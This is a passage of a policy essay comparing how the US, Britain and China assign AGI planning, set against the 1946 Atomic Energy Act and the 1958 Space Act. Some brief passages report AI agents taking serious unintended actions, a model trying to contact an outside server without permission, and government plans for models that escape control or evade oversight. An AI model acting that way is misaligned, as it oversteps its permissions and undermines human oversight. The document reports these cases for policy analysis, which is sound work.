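Clayton's background may be another reason. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term. His Senate confirmation hearing was on 15 July, so he had been an intelligence chief for less than three months. His experience is therefore closer to Ferguson's job than to a spymaster's, which may make him a better choice than his title suggests. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that he had received mostly positive marks in Washington, but that was only four days after the force's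 first meeting, too early to tell much about how the work will turn out.

Clayton's background doesn't remove the objection to his office, because the next director could be a career intelligence officer. Trump said that the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. A pastor worried about what chatbots are doing to teenagers might hesitate to approach the head of the intelligence agencies, and a civil liberties group worried about AI surveillance would have an even better reason to hesitate. Clayton could leave such meetings to Ferguson, whose agency already deals with consumers. Clayton's limited attention is a harder problem, because he still has to do an intelligence director's usual work on foreign threats.

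### Two reports in two weeks

The force and the Pentagon are due to report at almost the same time. The Pentagon must send its AGI report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The force's 120 days end on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. But Gold reported that the period started when the charter was adopted, which makes the deadline 12 February.

The dates look like a coincidence. Congress passed section 1535 more than nine months before the force existed, and the section does not require the Pentagon to send its findings to anyone outside Congress. Reuters' account of the first meeting does not mention the Steering Committee. The charter could contain a rule that connects the two reports, but no such rule is publicly known.

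Twelve days would be enough for Clayton's staff to read the Pentagon's report, but hardly enough to revise their own conclusions in response. Coordination has to happen earlier, and Michael is the obvious person to arrange it because the under secretary for research has a named seat on the Steering Committee. The defense secretary also belongs to the force, and the deputy secretary submits the Pentagon's report. If nobody compares the drafts, Congress and the President could receive different forecasts of China's progress.

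### Since the first meeting

Little about the force's work after October appears to be public. On 17 November legislators wrote to Clayton urging the force to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They listed four recent warnings. AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use. American banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent them. Companies in Japan had suffered a wave of attacks and data leaks. Researchers at Cohere, an AI company, reported that a Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission, although the legislators accepted that this did not prove malice.

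The legislators would hardly have asked for such an effort if they had known of one already under way. In their letter, they wanted Clayton to convene a meeting of AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. They wanted two civilian agencies to do most of the work after that. NIST would write the guidance and standards for defensive AI tools, and CISA would get the tools to the operators of critical infrastructure.

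## Atomic energy in 1946 and space in 1958

The United States has twice before had to choose between military and civilian leadership for a new technology with obvious military uses. In 1946 Congress transferred atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. In 1958 it divided space between the Pentagon and a new civilian agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Civilians won most of the formal authority both times, but the atomic commission spent its early years mainly on weapons, and the Pentagon kept a large space programme, part of it secret.

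### The Interim Committee

The War Department, which ran the Army, led the planning for atomic energy after the Second World War. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) explains that the name meant the committee would last only until a permanent body replaced it. Stimson wanted advice on wartime secrecy and publicity, postwar research and controls, and the laws the country would need. The committee is better known for recommending the use of the bomb against Japan.

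Stimson chaired the committee, and his assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive, stood in for him. The other members were James Byrnes, who represented President Harry Truman, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and three leaders of wartime science: Vannevar Bush, Karl Compton and James Conant. All eight were civilians, although the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the committee as mostly military officials. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the bomb, attended as a guest.

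The War Department controlled the committee without needing officers as members. It supplied the chair and held the secret files. An Army lieutenant took the minutes, and two more lieutenants revised the draft law.

The committee also had a scientific panel of four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who gave advice but did not vote. In July the committee agreed to ask them how many scientists and how much money a peacetime programme would need. In its reply of 17 August, the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel (1945) began with weapons, because these had dominated its members' wartime work. Although they worked for the War Department, the physicists also told its secretary, Stimson, that technical skill alone could not keep the country safe and that safety depended on preventing future wars.

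On 19 July, three days after the first atomic test, the Interim Committee discussed a draft law by Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a lawyer. The draft proposed a commission of nine, including two Army and two Navy officers. According to the committee's minutes (1945), Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the subject was mainly military and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison suggested protecting the services' interests through a separate military board and allowing the President to hand the whole field to the military in a war or threatened emergency. Groves wanted some members with military experience, though they need not represent the services.

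Conant also worried about the commission's "sweeping powers" over research, and Bush thought the rules on censorship were too broad. The committee's own scientists had privately raised most of the objections that other scientists would soon make in public. Although Conant and Bush did not get the all-civilian commission they wanted, they testified for the bill in October.

### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

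The draft became the May–Johnson bill, named after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. A part-time commission would have set policy, and a full-time administrator and deputy would have run the programme. The National WWII Museum notes that the President could in some circumstances have given those two jobs to military officers.

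*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, recounts that Groves, Bush and Conant told the House that only government control could prevent misuse. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, but many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. They had put up with military control of research during the war but expected to exchange ideas freely in peacetime.

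They objected especially to the penalties for breaking secrecy, which sources report differently. *The Manhattan Project* gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, the National WWII Museum gives five years and the same fine, and the American Physical Society (APS) gives up to ten years and $10,000. Any of these penalties could have ended a young physicist's career over a conversation with a foreign colleague.

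Their other main complaint was about accountability. In a petition, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge argued that the commission and its administrator would answer to nobody for how they made and enforced policy. Both would also be "virtually immune from outside criticism", because their security rules could hide the policies people might want to criticise. This is a better argument than the complaint about military officers, since a civilian agency with the same secrecy could escape criticism just as easily.

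May had allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. The physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to protest, and May agreed to a second, on 18 October. The scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and a large trade union federation supported their campaign. The scientists' group soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which in 2026 published a proposal for outside checks on the government's secret AI tests.

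The campaign probably succeeded because the scientists had built the bomb, which made it hard for the War Department to dismiss them as ignorant or naive. They also had allies in Congress, including Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who held up the bill through a procedural manoeuvre. By the end of the year, Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill.

### The compromise of 1946

Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. Groves opposed it because he thought its security rules were weak and the military's role was too small, and because he did not want civilians to keep the finished weapons. He also argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners, a reasonable point for any committee hoping to recruit leading scientists.

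Truman sided with McMahon on the main question. In a letter published by the Truman Library (1946), he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve. When a reporter asked him in March about Vandenberg's proposed changes, Truman replied that the military should be consulted, but that it was a mistake to think "only the military can guard the national security" (Truman Library transcript, 1946). He wanted civilians who answered directly to him to take full responsibility for economic benefits, defence and relations with other countries.

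The House passed a version that put one military representative on the commission. According to Time, the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept this, and the House gave way. Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946, and the new commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

*Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) set up three bodies.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
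| Atomic Energy Commission | Five full-time commissioners, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent | Owned and ran the programme, including weapons production |
| General Advisory Committee | Nine people from civilian life, appointed by the President | Advised on science and technology, meeting at least four times a year |
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the War and Navy departments, chosen by their secretaries | Advised on military uses and could object to the commission's decisions |

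The 1946 law barred commissioners from any other employment, which kept out serving officers, although it did not explicitly call them civilians. It reserved one job, head of the commission's Division of Military Application, for a member of the armed forces.

The Military Liaison Committee had much more power than its name suggests. The commission had to consult it on every matter the committee considered relevant to military uses, so the commissioners could not withhold a subject from the officers by calling it civilian. Each side had to keep the other fully informed. If the committee thought a decision would harm the services, it could complain to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, and either could ask the President for a final ruling.

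Congress strengthened the committee three years later. In *An Act To amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1949), it added the Air Force and gave the committee a paid chairman, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. A serving officer could hold the job. The committee's complaints now went through the secretary of defense, whose new department had absorbed the old ones.

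Civilian departments have no comparable right in the Pentagon's planning for AGI. If Congress swapped the civilian and military roles in the 1946 arrangement, the Commerce Department could demand to see any of the Steering Committee's work that affected civilians, and could appeal to the President. This would cost little and leave the Pentagon in charge. It would also help with problems that involve several departments, such as a company losing control of a model that both the military and hospitals use.

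The scientists had less success on secrecy. The National WWII Museum credits them with loosening the restrictions on sharing knowledge. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an archive entry begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein, stresses that late changes added harsh punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. Both accounts can be partly right, since the law encouraged independent research but still treated much knowledge as dangerous. Moving control from the Army to civilians did not bring the openness that many supporters of the move had wanted.

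### Did civilian control change the work?

The commission made weapons from the start. Congress had made the country's defence and security the law's "paramount objective", ahead of public welfare, living standards, private enterprise and world peace. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* refers to the commission's "early concentration on the military atom", which produced advanced weapons and made nuclear submarines possible. Private companies could not build a nuclear power industry until Congress changed the law in 1954.

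The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, while a civilian agency was responsible for making them. This counts against the idea that civilian control alone keeps a technology peaceful. Civilian leadership may still have made a difference, since the Cold War would have pushed any agency towards weapons, and the Army might have built even more, or built them sooner.

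Civilian control made a clearer difference to custody, meaning who physically held the weapons. Under Truman, the commission kept almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. From President Dwight Eisenhower's time onwards, the military gained custody of nearly every weapon, though it still needed the President's authority to use them. Civilian custody had always depended on the President's discretion, because the law allowed him to order the commission to deliver weapons. Eisenhower used that power far more than Truman did, so custody shifted without Congress substantially changing the law.

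### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, a few weeks after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, the commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, for what became their best-known advice. Some scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", hundreds of times as powerful as the weapons the United States already had.

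Oppenheimer chaired the meeting on 29 and 30 October. Before deciding, the advisers heard from the heads of the Joint Chiefs and the Military Liaison Committee, a senior State Department official and the commission's own intelligence staff. The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that an imaginative, coordinated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present would support a high-priority programme.

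Their technical reasons were that nobody could be sure a design would work without building and testing it, and that the bomb might not destroy more territory per dollar than existing ones. Their moral reasons were at least as important. The bomb's power had no natural limit, because designers could keep adding cheap fuel, and using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians. Six members wrote that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted to link American restraint to a pledge by other countries.

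The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report, they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, studies of how to increase production of nuclear material, and a project to improve existing bombs with small amounts of hydrogen fuel. They thought the country's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. They disagreed with the hydrogen bomb's supporters partly about which weapons would best defend the country, and the civilian committee brought scientific knowledge to that question that a panel of officers would have lacked.

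The five commissioners were divided, as their chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman in the memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted secret talks with the Soviet Union first. If the talks failed, or seemed unlikely to work soon, Dean and Strauss would go ahead with the weapon, provided the Defense Department agreed.

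Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would risk giving the Soviet Union a monopoly and might shake the confidence of allies in Europe. Smyth doubted the bomb's military value even if the Soviets built one, and pointed out that the United States could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Both arguments recur in debates about pausing AI. Smyth's point about reversing a decision was reasonable, but it assumed that a delay would not let a rival gain a lead that the United States couldn't close.

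The commission's reporting line worked well here. Lilienthal sent the memorandum straight to Truman without giving copies to the secretaries of state and defense, although Strauss had wanted to wait for the two departments' views. Lilienthal attached the advisers' report and statements from three commissioners, so Truman saw the strongest disagreements before anybody could edit them out. The Steering Committee's members have no such direct route to the President.

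Truman asked a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson for advice on the hydrogen bomb. Acheson and Johnson favoured going ahead with work on it, while Lilienthal objected in person. McMahon, who had written the law on civilian control, was one of the bomb's keenest supporters in Congress.

On 31 January 1950 Truman overruled the advisers and announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). He cited his duty as commander in chief to ensure the country could defend itself. He also told the commission and the Defense Department to decide jointly how large and fast the programme should be, which gave the Pentagon an equal say over the pace of the civilian commission's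 most important project. Foster later recalled this instruction in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, when he was acting defense secretary.

Truman, Acheson, Johnson, McMahon and all five commissioners were civilians, and they disagreed with each other, so this was not a case of the military defeating the civilians. Civilian leadership gave the opponents a strong position from which to argue, but it did not decide the outcome.

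Whether the advisers were right is still arguable. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, well within their five-year estimate. They had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would build one within a decade, but it tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct, because the United States could have waited without much danger. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since restraint might have been safe for the United States and still failed to stop the Soviet programme.

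The public had little chance to judge the decision at the time. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for Truman to explain it, and the commissioners had warned that people would otherwise rely on leaks and guesswork. But Truman's short statement gave none of the arguments for or against, and the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. Civilian agencies can also punish scientists for unwelcome advice. In 1954 the commission, by then under Strauss, took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that dwelt on his opposition to the bomb.

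### NASA and the Pentagon in 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Pentagon had a strong claim to lead the American response. The armed services had the rockets, the launch sites and most of the engineers. A new civilian agency would have to borrow or duplicate much of this. An Army team launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, and in February the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which temporarily took charge of the country's space projects.

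Eisenhower, a former general, at first leaned towards leaving space with the Pentagon, mainly to avoid duplication. His science adviser, James Killian, and Vice President Richard Nixon argued for a separate agency. Nixon thought that peaceful research would look better abroad if the military did not run it. Killian and many other scientists worried that officers would neglect exploration whenever it competed with missiles for money, and that secrecy would hinder research.

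In March, Eisenhower accepted advice from Killian, the budget director and a committee on government organisation to build the new agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian body that had studied flight since 1915 and had long worked closely with the armed services. This eased much of the worry about duplication, because NASA would start with about 8,000 employees and several working laboratories. A civilian AGI agency would be far easier to create if it could also start from an existing body, such as the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, though that centre is very small by comparison.

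Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958, and NASA opened on 1 October. Congress put NASA in charge of American activities in space, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or the country's defence, which would go to the Pentagon. The exception also covered military research. If it was unclear who should run a project, the President would decide, with advice from a new council that he chaired.

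The division was workable because officials could usually tell what a project was for. A probe to the Moon belonged to NASA and a satellite to warn of missile attacks belonged to the Pentagon, even if both went up on similar rockets. NASA and the Pentagon still fought over people and equipment. The Army gave up its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1958 but kept Wernher von Braun's rocket team until 1960.

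Congress also created a Civilian–Military Liaison Committee, with equal numbers from NASA and the Pentagon and a chairman appointed by the President. Congress took the idea from the atomic energy law but left out the provision that had made the earlier committee strong. Members could consult and exchange information but could not make decisions, and only the head of NASA or the defense secretary could take a dispute to the President. Senior officials soon began dealing with each other directly. In 1960 they set up a coordinating board whose members could make commitments for their own agencies. President Lyndon Johnson abolished the unused liaison committee in 1965.

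The experience of the space liaison committee suggests that adding a few civilian contacts may not be enough to balance a defence-led AGI committee. The atomic Military Liaison Committee mattered because the Atomic Energy Commission had something the services badly needed and had to consult them by law. The space committee had neither advantage. Its replacement worked better mainly because its members had authority over programmes and budgets.

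### The secret space programme

While officials were debating the new agency in public, Eisenhower approved a spy satellite programme called Corona in February 1958 and gave it to the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force. They disguised the launches as a research project called Discoverer. After a long run of failures, a capsule came back in August 1960 with film of more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights had covered. The National Reconnaissance Office took charge of such satellites from 1961, and the government did not admit that the office existed until 1992.

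Few of the legislators who voted for the Space Act can have known about Corona. They thought they were dividing one national space programme into a civilian part and a military part, but Corona was already a third part, which Congress as a whole couldn't oversee. NASA's openness also helped American spying. Since the mid-1950s, American planners had hoped that peaceful satellites would accustom other governments to foreign spacecraft passing overhead, and so make it harder for them to object to spy satellites later.

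NASA was still a real civilian agency. It ran the Moon landings, published its science and worked with other countries in ways that would have been difficult for the Pentagon. The secret satellites were also valuable, because they showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. But the Pentagon's space spending overtook NASA's again in the early 1980s, so creating a leading civilian agency did not ensure that the civilian programme would stay larger.

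### Where the comparison with AI holds

In 1945, people planning for atomic energy had to separate ordinary research from work that needed control, a problem AI policymakers would recognise. Conant wanted university scientists to be free to work with small amounts of dangerous material, and the Interim Committee agreed that the law should require a "quantitative borderline" between the two kinds of work. Congress wrote a version of this into law in 1946, allowing research laboratories to keep equipment that produced nuclear material as long as it could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

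Governments have tried to draw a similar line for AI by counting the calculations used to train a model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) reported that 10²⁶ calculations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Belfield finds the nuclear analogy appealing because training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive nuclear good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

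Belfield argues that regulators could therefore concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies. But he accepts that the case would be much weaker if training became cheaper through better algorithms, or if companies could spread it across many sites. This weakness is serious because a model that needs an enormous data centre one year may need a much smaller one a few years later, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly. The American government has since moved away from counting calculations. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order that used the threshold, and officials now rely on the NSA's secret hacking tests.

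Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments eventually take authority over any technology that has both civilian and military uses and changes the balance of power between states. He expects AI to split permanently into a commercial track and a classified one for national security. The two would have different data and rules, and the public couldn't see or measure the classified track's abilities. The NSA's private scrutiny of unreleased models makes this split more plausible than it was when he wrote in March. The split resembles space after 1958 more than atomic energy after 1946, because an open programme and a secret one would develop side by side.

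### Where it fails

The largest difference is that in 1946 the government already owned the bomb programme, and Congress only had to choose which part of the government would run it. Truman insisted that the government be the "exclusive owner and producer" of nuclear material because he thought the drawbacks of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of private ownership. The law made it illegal for anyone to own such material or, apart from some research, to produce it without the commission's permission.

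The Atomic Energy Commission could stop a programme by telling its own staff and contractors to stop, but the Steering Committee can only plan. Companies build and own the strongest AI models, and they take part in the June 2026 testing scheme voluntarily. Unless Congress took up something like the 2024 proposal for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, choosing a civilian or a defence leader for the committee would decide who gives advice and writes Pentagon policy, but not who controls AGI.

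No government has a monopoly over AI either, and a lead in AI is harder to protect than the American lead in atomic weapons was in 1946. China has strong AI companies, and some of them publish models that anyone can download. Grogan argues that these models now match the best commercial ones, and that cheap training has ended the advantage of the largest companies. The first claim looks too strong, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell far behind the best American models in government tests of hacking ability in July. But a model a few months behind the leaders can still be very useful to an army or a criminal.

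Grogan points out that a government with its own copy of an openly published model can use it without a company's permission, and no company can withdraw it. The government could therefore have secure access to a capable AI system without owning the industry, whereas in 1946 it needed a monopoly to be sure of having atomic weapons on its own terms. But unlike Truman's monopoly, this arrangement would not keep the technology from others, because everyone else could have a copy too.

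The many civilian uses of AI also make it hard to copy the arrangements of 1946. Lilienthal and his colleagues told Truman that the hydrogen bomb had no apparent peacetime use, so a decision to build or not to build it affected few ordinary businesses. A single rule for advanced AI could affect schools, hospitals, software companies and the Army. That is a good reason to include civilian departments in the planning, but a single AI commission with the powers of the Atomic Energy Commission would control far more of ordinary life than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

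Many of the scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill had worked on a government project and had no product to sell, whereas most people with direct knowledge of the strongest AI models work for the companies that make them. Congress could still reserve seats for independent scientists, as it did on the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, but they would need access to company models to advise with the same authority as that committee.

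Space offers a more flexible precedent, because NASA and the Pentagon could share a technology without either owning all of it. But AI is harder to sort by purpose than satellites are. The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos to find weak points in networks, and a hospital could use the same model to repair its software. Officials could assign weapons applications to the Pentagon and medical ones to a health department. They would still have to decide who plans for a model that escapes its developer's control, since it would then have no assigned purpose.

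## How Britain and China assign the work

British officials have begun to plan for a model that escapes its developer's control. The AI Security Institute, a research body in the prime minister's part of government, is doing the work with the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The defence ministry is not in charge. China's leaders have published far less about who plans for AGI. The American choice between civilian and defence leadership doesn't fully apply there, because the Communist Party directs both the ministries and the army.

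### A civilian institute with intelligence officials as advisers

The Institute is the British counterpart of CAISI. It began in 2023 as a taskforce in the science and technology department, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to test advanced models because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

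Several of the risks touched on national security, so the taskforce recruited national security officials to its advisory board. According to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, they included GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler, deputy national security adviser Matt Collins, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included AI researchers such as Paul Christiano. The taskforce chose another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, to speak for the public services that would use AI. None of the three security officials came from the defence ministry, although defence was part of Collins's brief.

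The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Keast-Butler and Collins stayed on as advisers, according to the AI Security Institute's account of its first year. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers then and now has more than a hundred technical experts.

Britain got the kind of hacking expertise that the NSA offers by making the head of GCHQ an adviser to a civilian team. This was easier in Britain because GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary, while an American civilian agency that wants the NSA's help has to get it from the Pentagon.

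On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the Institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. According to a letter published by the UK Parliament, the laboratory helps the Institute assess scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses.

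The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the partnership as a sign that ministers were turning towards using frontier AI in defence. It warned that the models' own security flaws could endanger the country. That warning is fair, but it is mainly an objection to armed forces using the models, and the letter describes the laboratory as helping to assess them. The laboratory also did not supervise the UK institute, which stayed in the science department and worked with it as a partner.

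Civilian leadership did not prevent accidents at the Institute. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that several AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of these incidents, and the Institute reported at least one of its own. A body that tests dangerous models needs strong containment, whichever department it belongs to.

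### The move to the prime minister's office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon moved AI policy to the centre of government. On 24 July he announced a new AI Taskforce to run the government's AI strategy, improve public services and promote growth. It has little in common with the 2023 taskforce besides the name. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) compares the new body to the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

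Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads it from day to day and attends Cabinet. The same announcement moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. At the end of November, the Institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still listed the Institute as part of the science department.

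This resembles the reported American plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. In both countries the head of government's staff wanted the testers closer, and the testers did not move to the defence ministry. But Trump had already given the NSA's director the key decision about which models to test for hacking, while Burnham does not seem to have given GCHQ or the defence ministry any comparable power.

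### Does any British body plan for AGI?

No British body appears to have a published mandate to plan for AGI by name, though three bodies come closest. Ministers talk about "frontier AI" and, lately, about AI that improves itself.

| Body | Leader | Answers to | Defence ministry's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee | Andy Burnham | The Cabinet | Not published |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Lord Vallance | The prime minister, the AI minister and the cabinet secretary | None announced |
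| AI Security Institute | Henry de Zoete | The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Partner, through its research laboratory |

Burnham announced the Cabinet committee on 30 November and told MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He based the warning partly on the letter from the Institute's directors, who believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote, according to Self (2026) in *Burnham*, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. If they are right, a government that waits for proof will start planning too late.

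*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the committee's purpose as unlocking the benefits of AI while managing it safely. It names only one member, Burnham, who will be the chair, and does not mention AGI. The committee will probably discuss self-improving AI, given the occasion, but nobody outside government can yet tell whether it must produce a forecast or a plan.

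Burnham's committee could be much more powerful than either American body. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* explains that the prime minister decides who sits on cabinet committees and that their decisions bind the whole government. By contrast, neither the Pentagon's committee nor Clayton can give orders to the Commerce Department.

It is not known whether the defence secretary will have a seat. The government last updated its public list of committees on 23 September, two months before Burnham's announcement. In May, under the previous prime minister, the four members of the committee on digital matters and technology did not include the defence secretary, according to an older version of the list, the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership*. The defence secretary did sit on the National Security Council, which could also take up AGI.

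Even a full list of members would reveal little about the work. When Jarvis (2026), in *National Security Council*, was asked in April how often one committee had met, he replied that the government does not normally disclose meetings, discussions or attendance. Congress ordered the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of its AGI report. If the Pentagon's compliance is more than nominal, the public could learn more from a committee of American generals and defence officials than from a civilian committee in London.

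Civilians seem to be responsible for forecasting too. In July the Government Office for Science, which serves the chief scientific adviser, published five scenarios for the future of AI so that departments could test their policies against them (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Senator Banks made a similar request of the Pentagon when he urged it to prepare for several possible futures, but the British scenarios are public and concern policy in general.

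Britain's defence ministry appears mostly as a user of AI. On 2 December Narayan announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies. The Cabinet Office released *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) jointly with the Treasury and the defence ministry. The ministry may well do its own confidential planning for AGI, as it should, but it has no visible role in leading the national effort.

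### Planning for loss of control

The work on runaway models is the most concrete. In October ministers asked how the country should respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are studying how to respond, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

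Ministers are also considering using a cybersecurity bill now before Parliament to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. They want to find a way for people to report near misses as well as incidents. A company could learn from an agent that almost escaped, but under a rule that covers only incidents, it would not have to report it.

In Washington, no permanent body is responsible for this problem, although the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a study of it. Britain's arrangement is better in theory, but so far it consists of officials studying the question, and neither country has shown that its plan would work.

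Britain has put money into this work, whereas Congress gave the Pentagon's committee no budget. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Only part of that money will go to the Institute.

Burnham also asked the Institute to publish its directors' warning, which it did on the day he spoke to MPs. American officials, by contrast, had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing for a time. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted this letter public because it supported the international agreement he hopes to reach when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Publishing a letter that embarrassed him would be a better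 test of the Institute's independence.

Britain is therefore good evidence that a government can use intelligence and defence expertise without giving defence leaders control. It doesn't show that civilians plan better, since nobody has seen the resulting plans. The United States also couldn't simply copy Britain's approach. A prime minister with a majority in Parliament can move an institute by announcing it, whereas American supporters of AGI planning had a practical reason to attach their proposal to the defence act, one of the few bills that almost always pass Congress. The Pentagon may have got its committee partly because of how Congress makes law, and not because legislators had compared departments and decided it was the best choice.

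### Party, state and army in China

China does not appear to have given any single body a public mandate to plan for AGI. In April 2023, though, the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party leaders, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously and to guard against its risks. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the undefined terms in section 1535.

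Four bodies have the most obvious claims to the work.

| Body | Belongs to | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party | Directs science and technology policy |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party | Directs policy on the internet and data; its office also regulates public AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission | State | Plans the economy |
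| Central Military Commission | Party and state | Commands the armed forces |

In China, party commissions set the direction and ministries carry it out. The party created the science commission in 2023 and made the science ministry its working office, so the same officials serve the party and the state. The development commission is an ordinary government body that answers to the State Council, the country's cabinet.

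On 3 November 2026 the development commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The State Council had listed a draft AI law in its plans as early as 2023. The commission is an economic planning agency, which makes it a natural place to weigh safety against growth, and its role is much closer to that of the US Commerce Department than to the Pentagon's.

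The Central Military Commission is separate from China's defence ministry, which mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces and does not command troops. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and leads the Communist Party. The army owes its loyalty to the party, which differs from civilian control in a democracy, where soldiers answer to whichever government voters elect.

Almost nothing is public about how the military commission is planning for AGI. In November 2017, however, the science ministry set up an office that brought civilian and military bodies together to carry out the national AI plan. Most of its fifteen members were civilian, but two, the equipment department and the science and technology commission, belonged to the military commission. A civilian ministry led the office and the army had seats, the reverse of the Steering Committee, which has no seats for civilian departments.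 Public sources don't make clear whether the office still matters.

### Military-civil fusion

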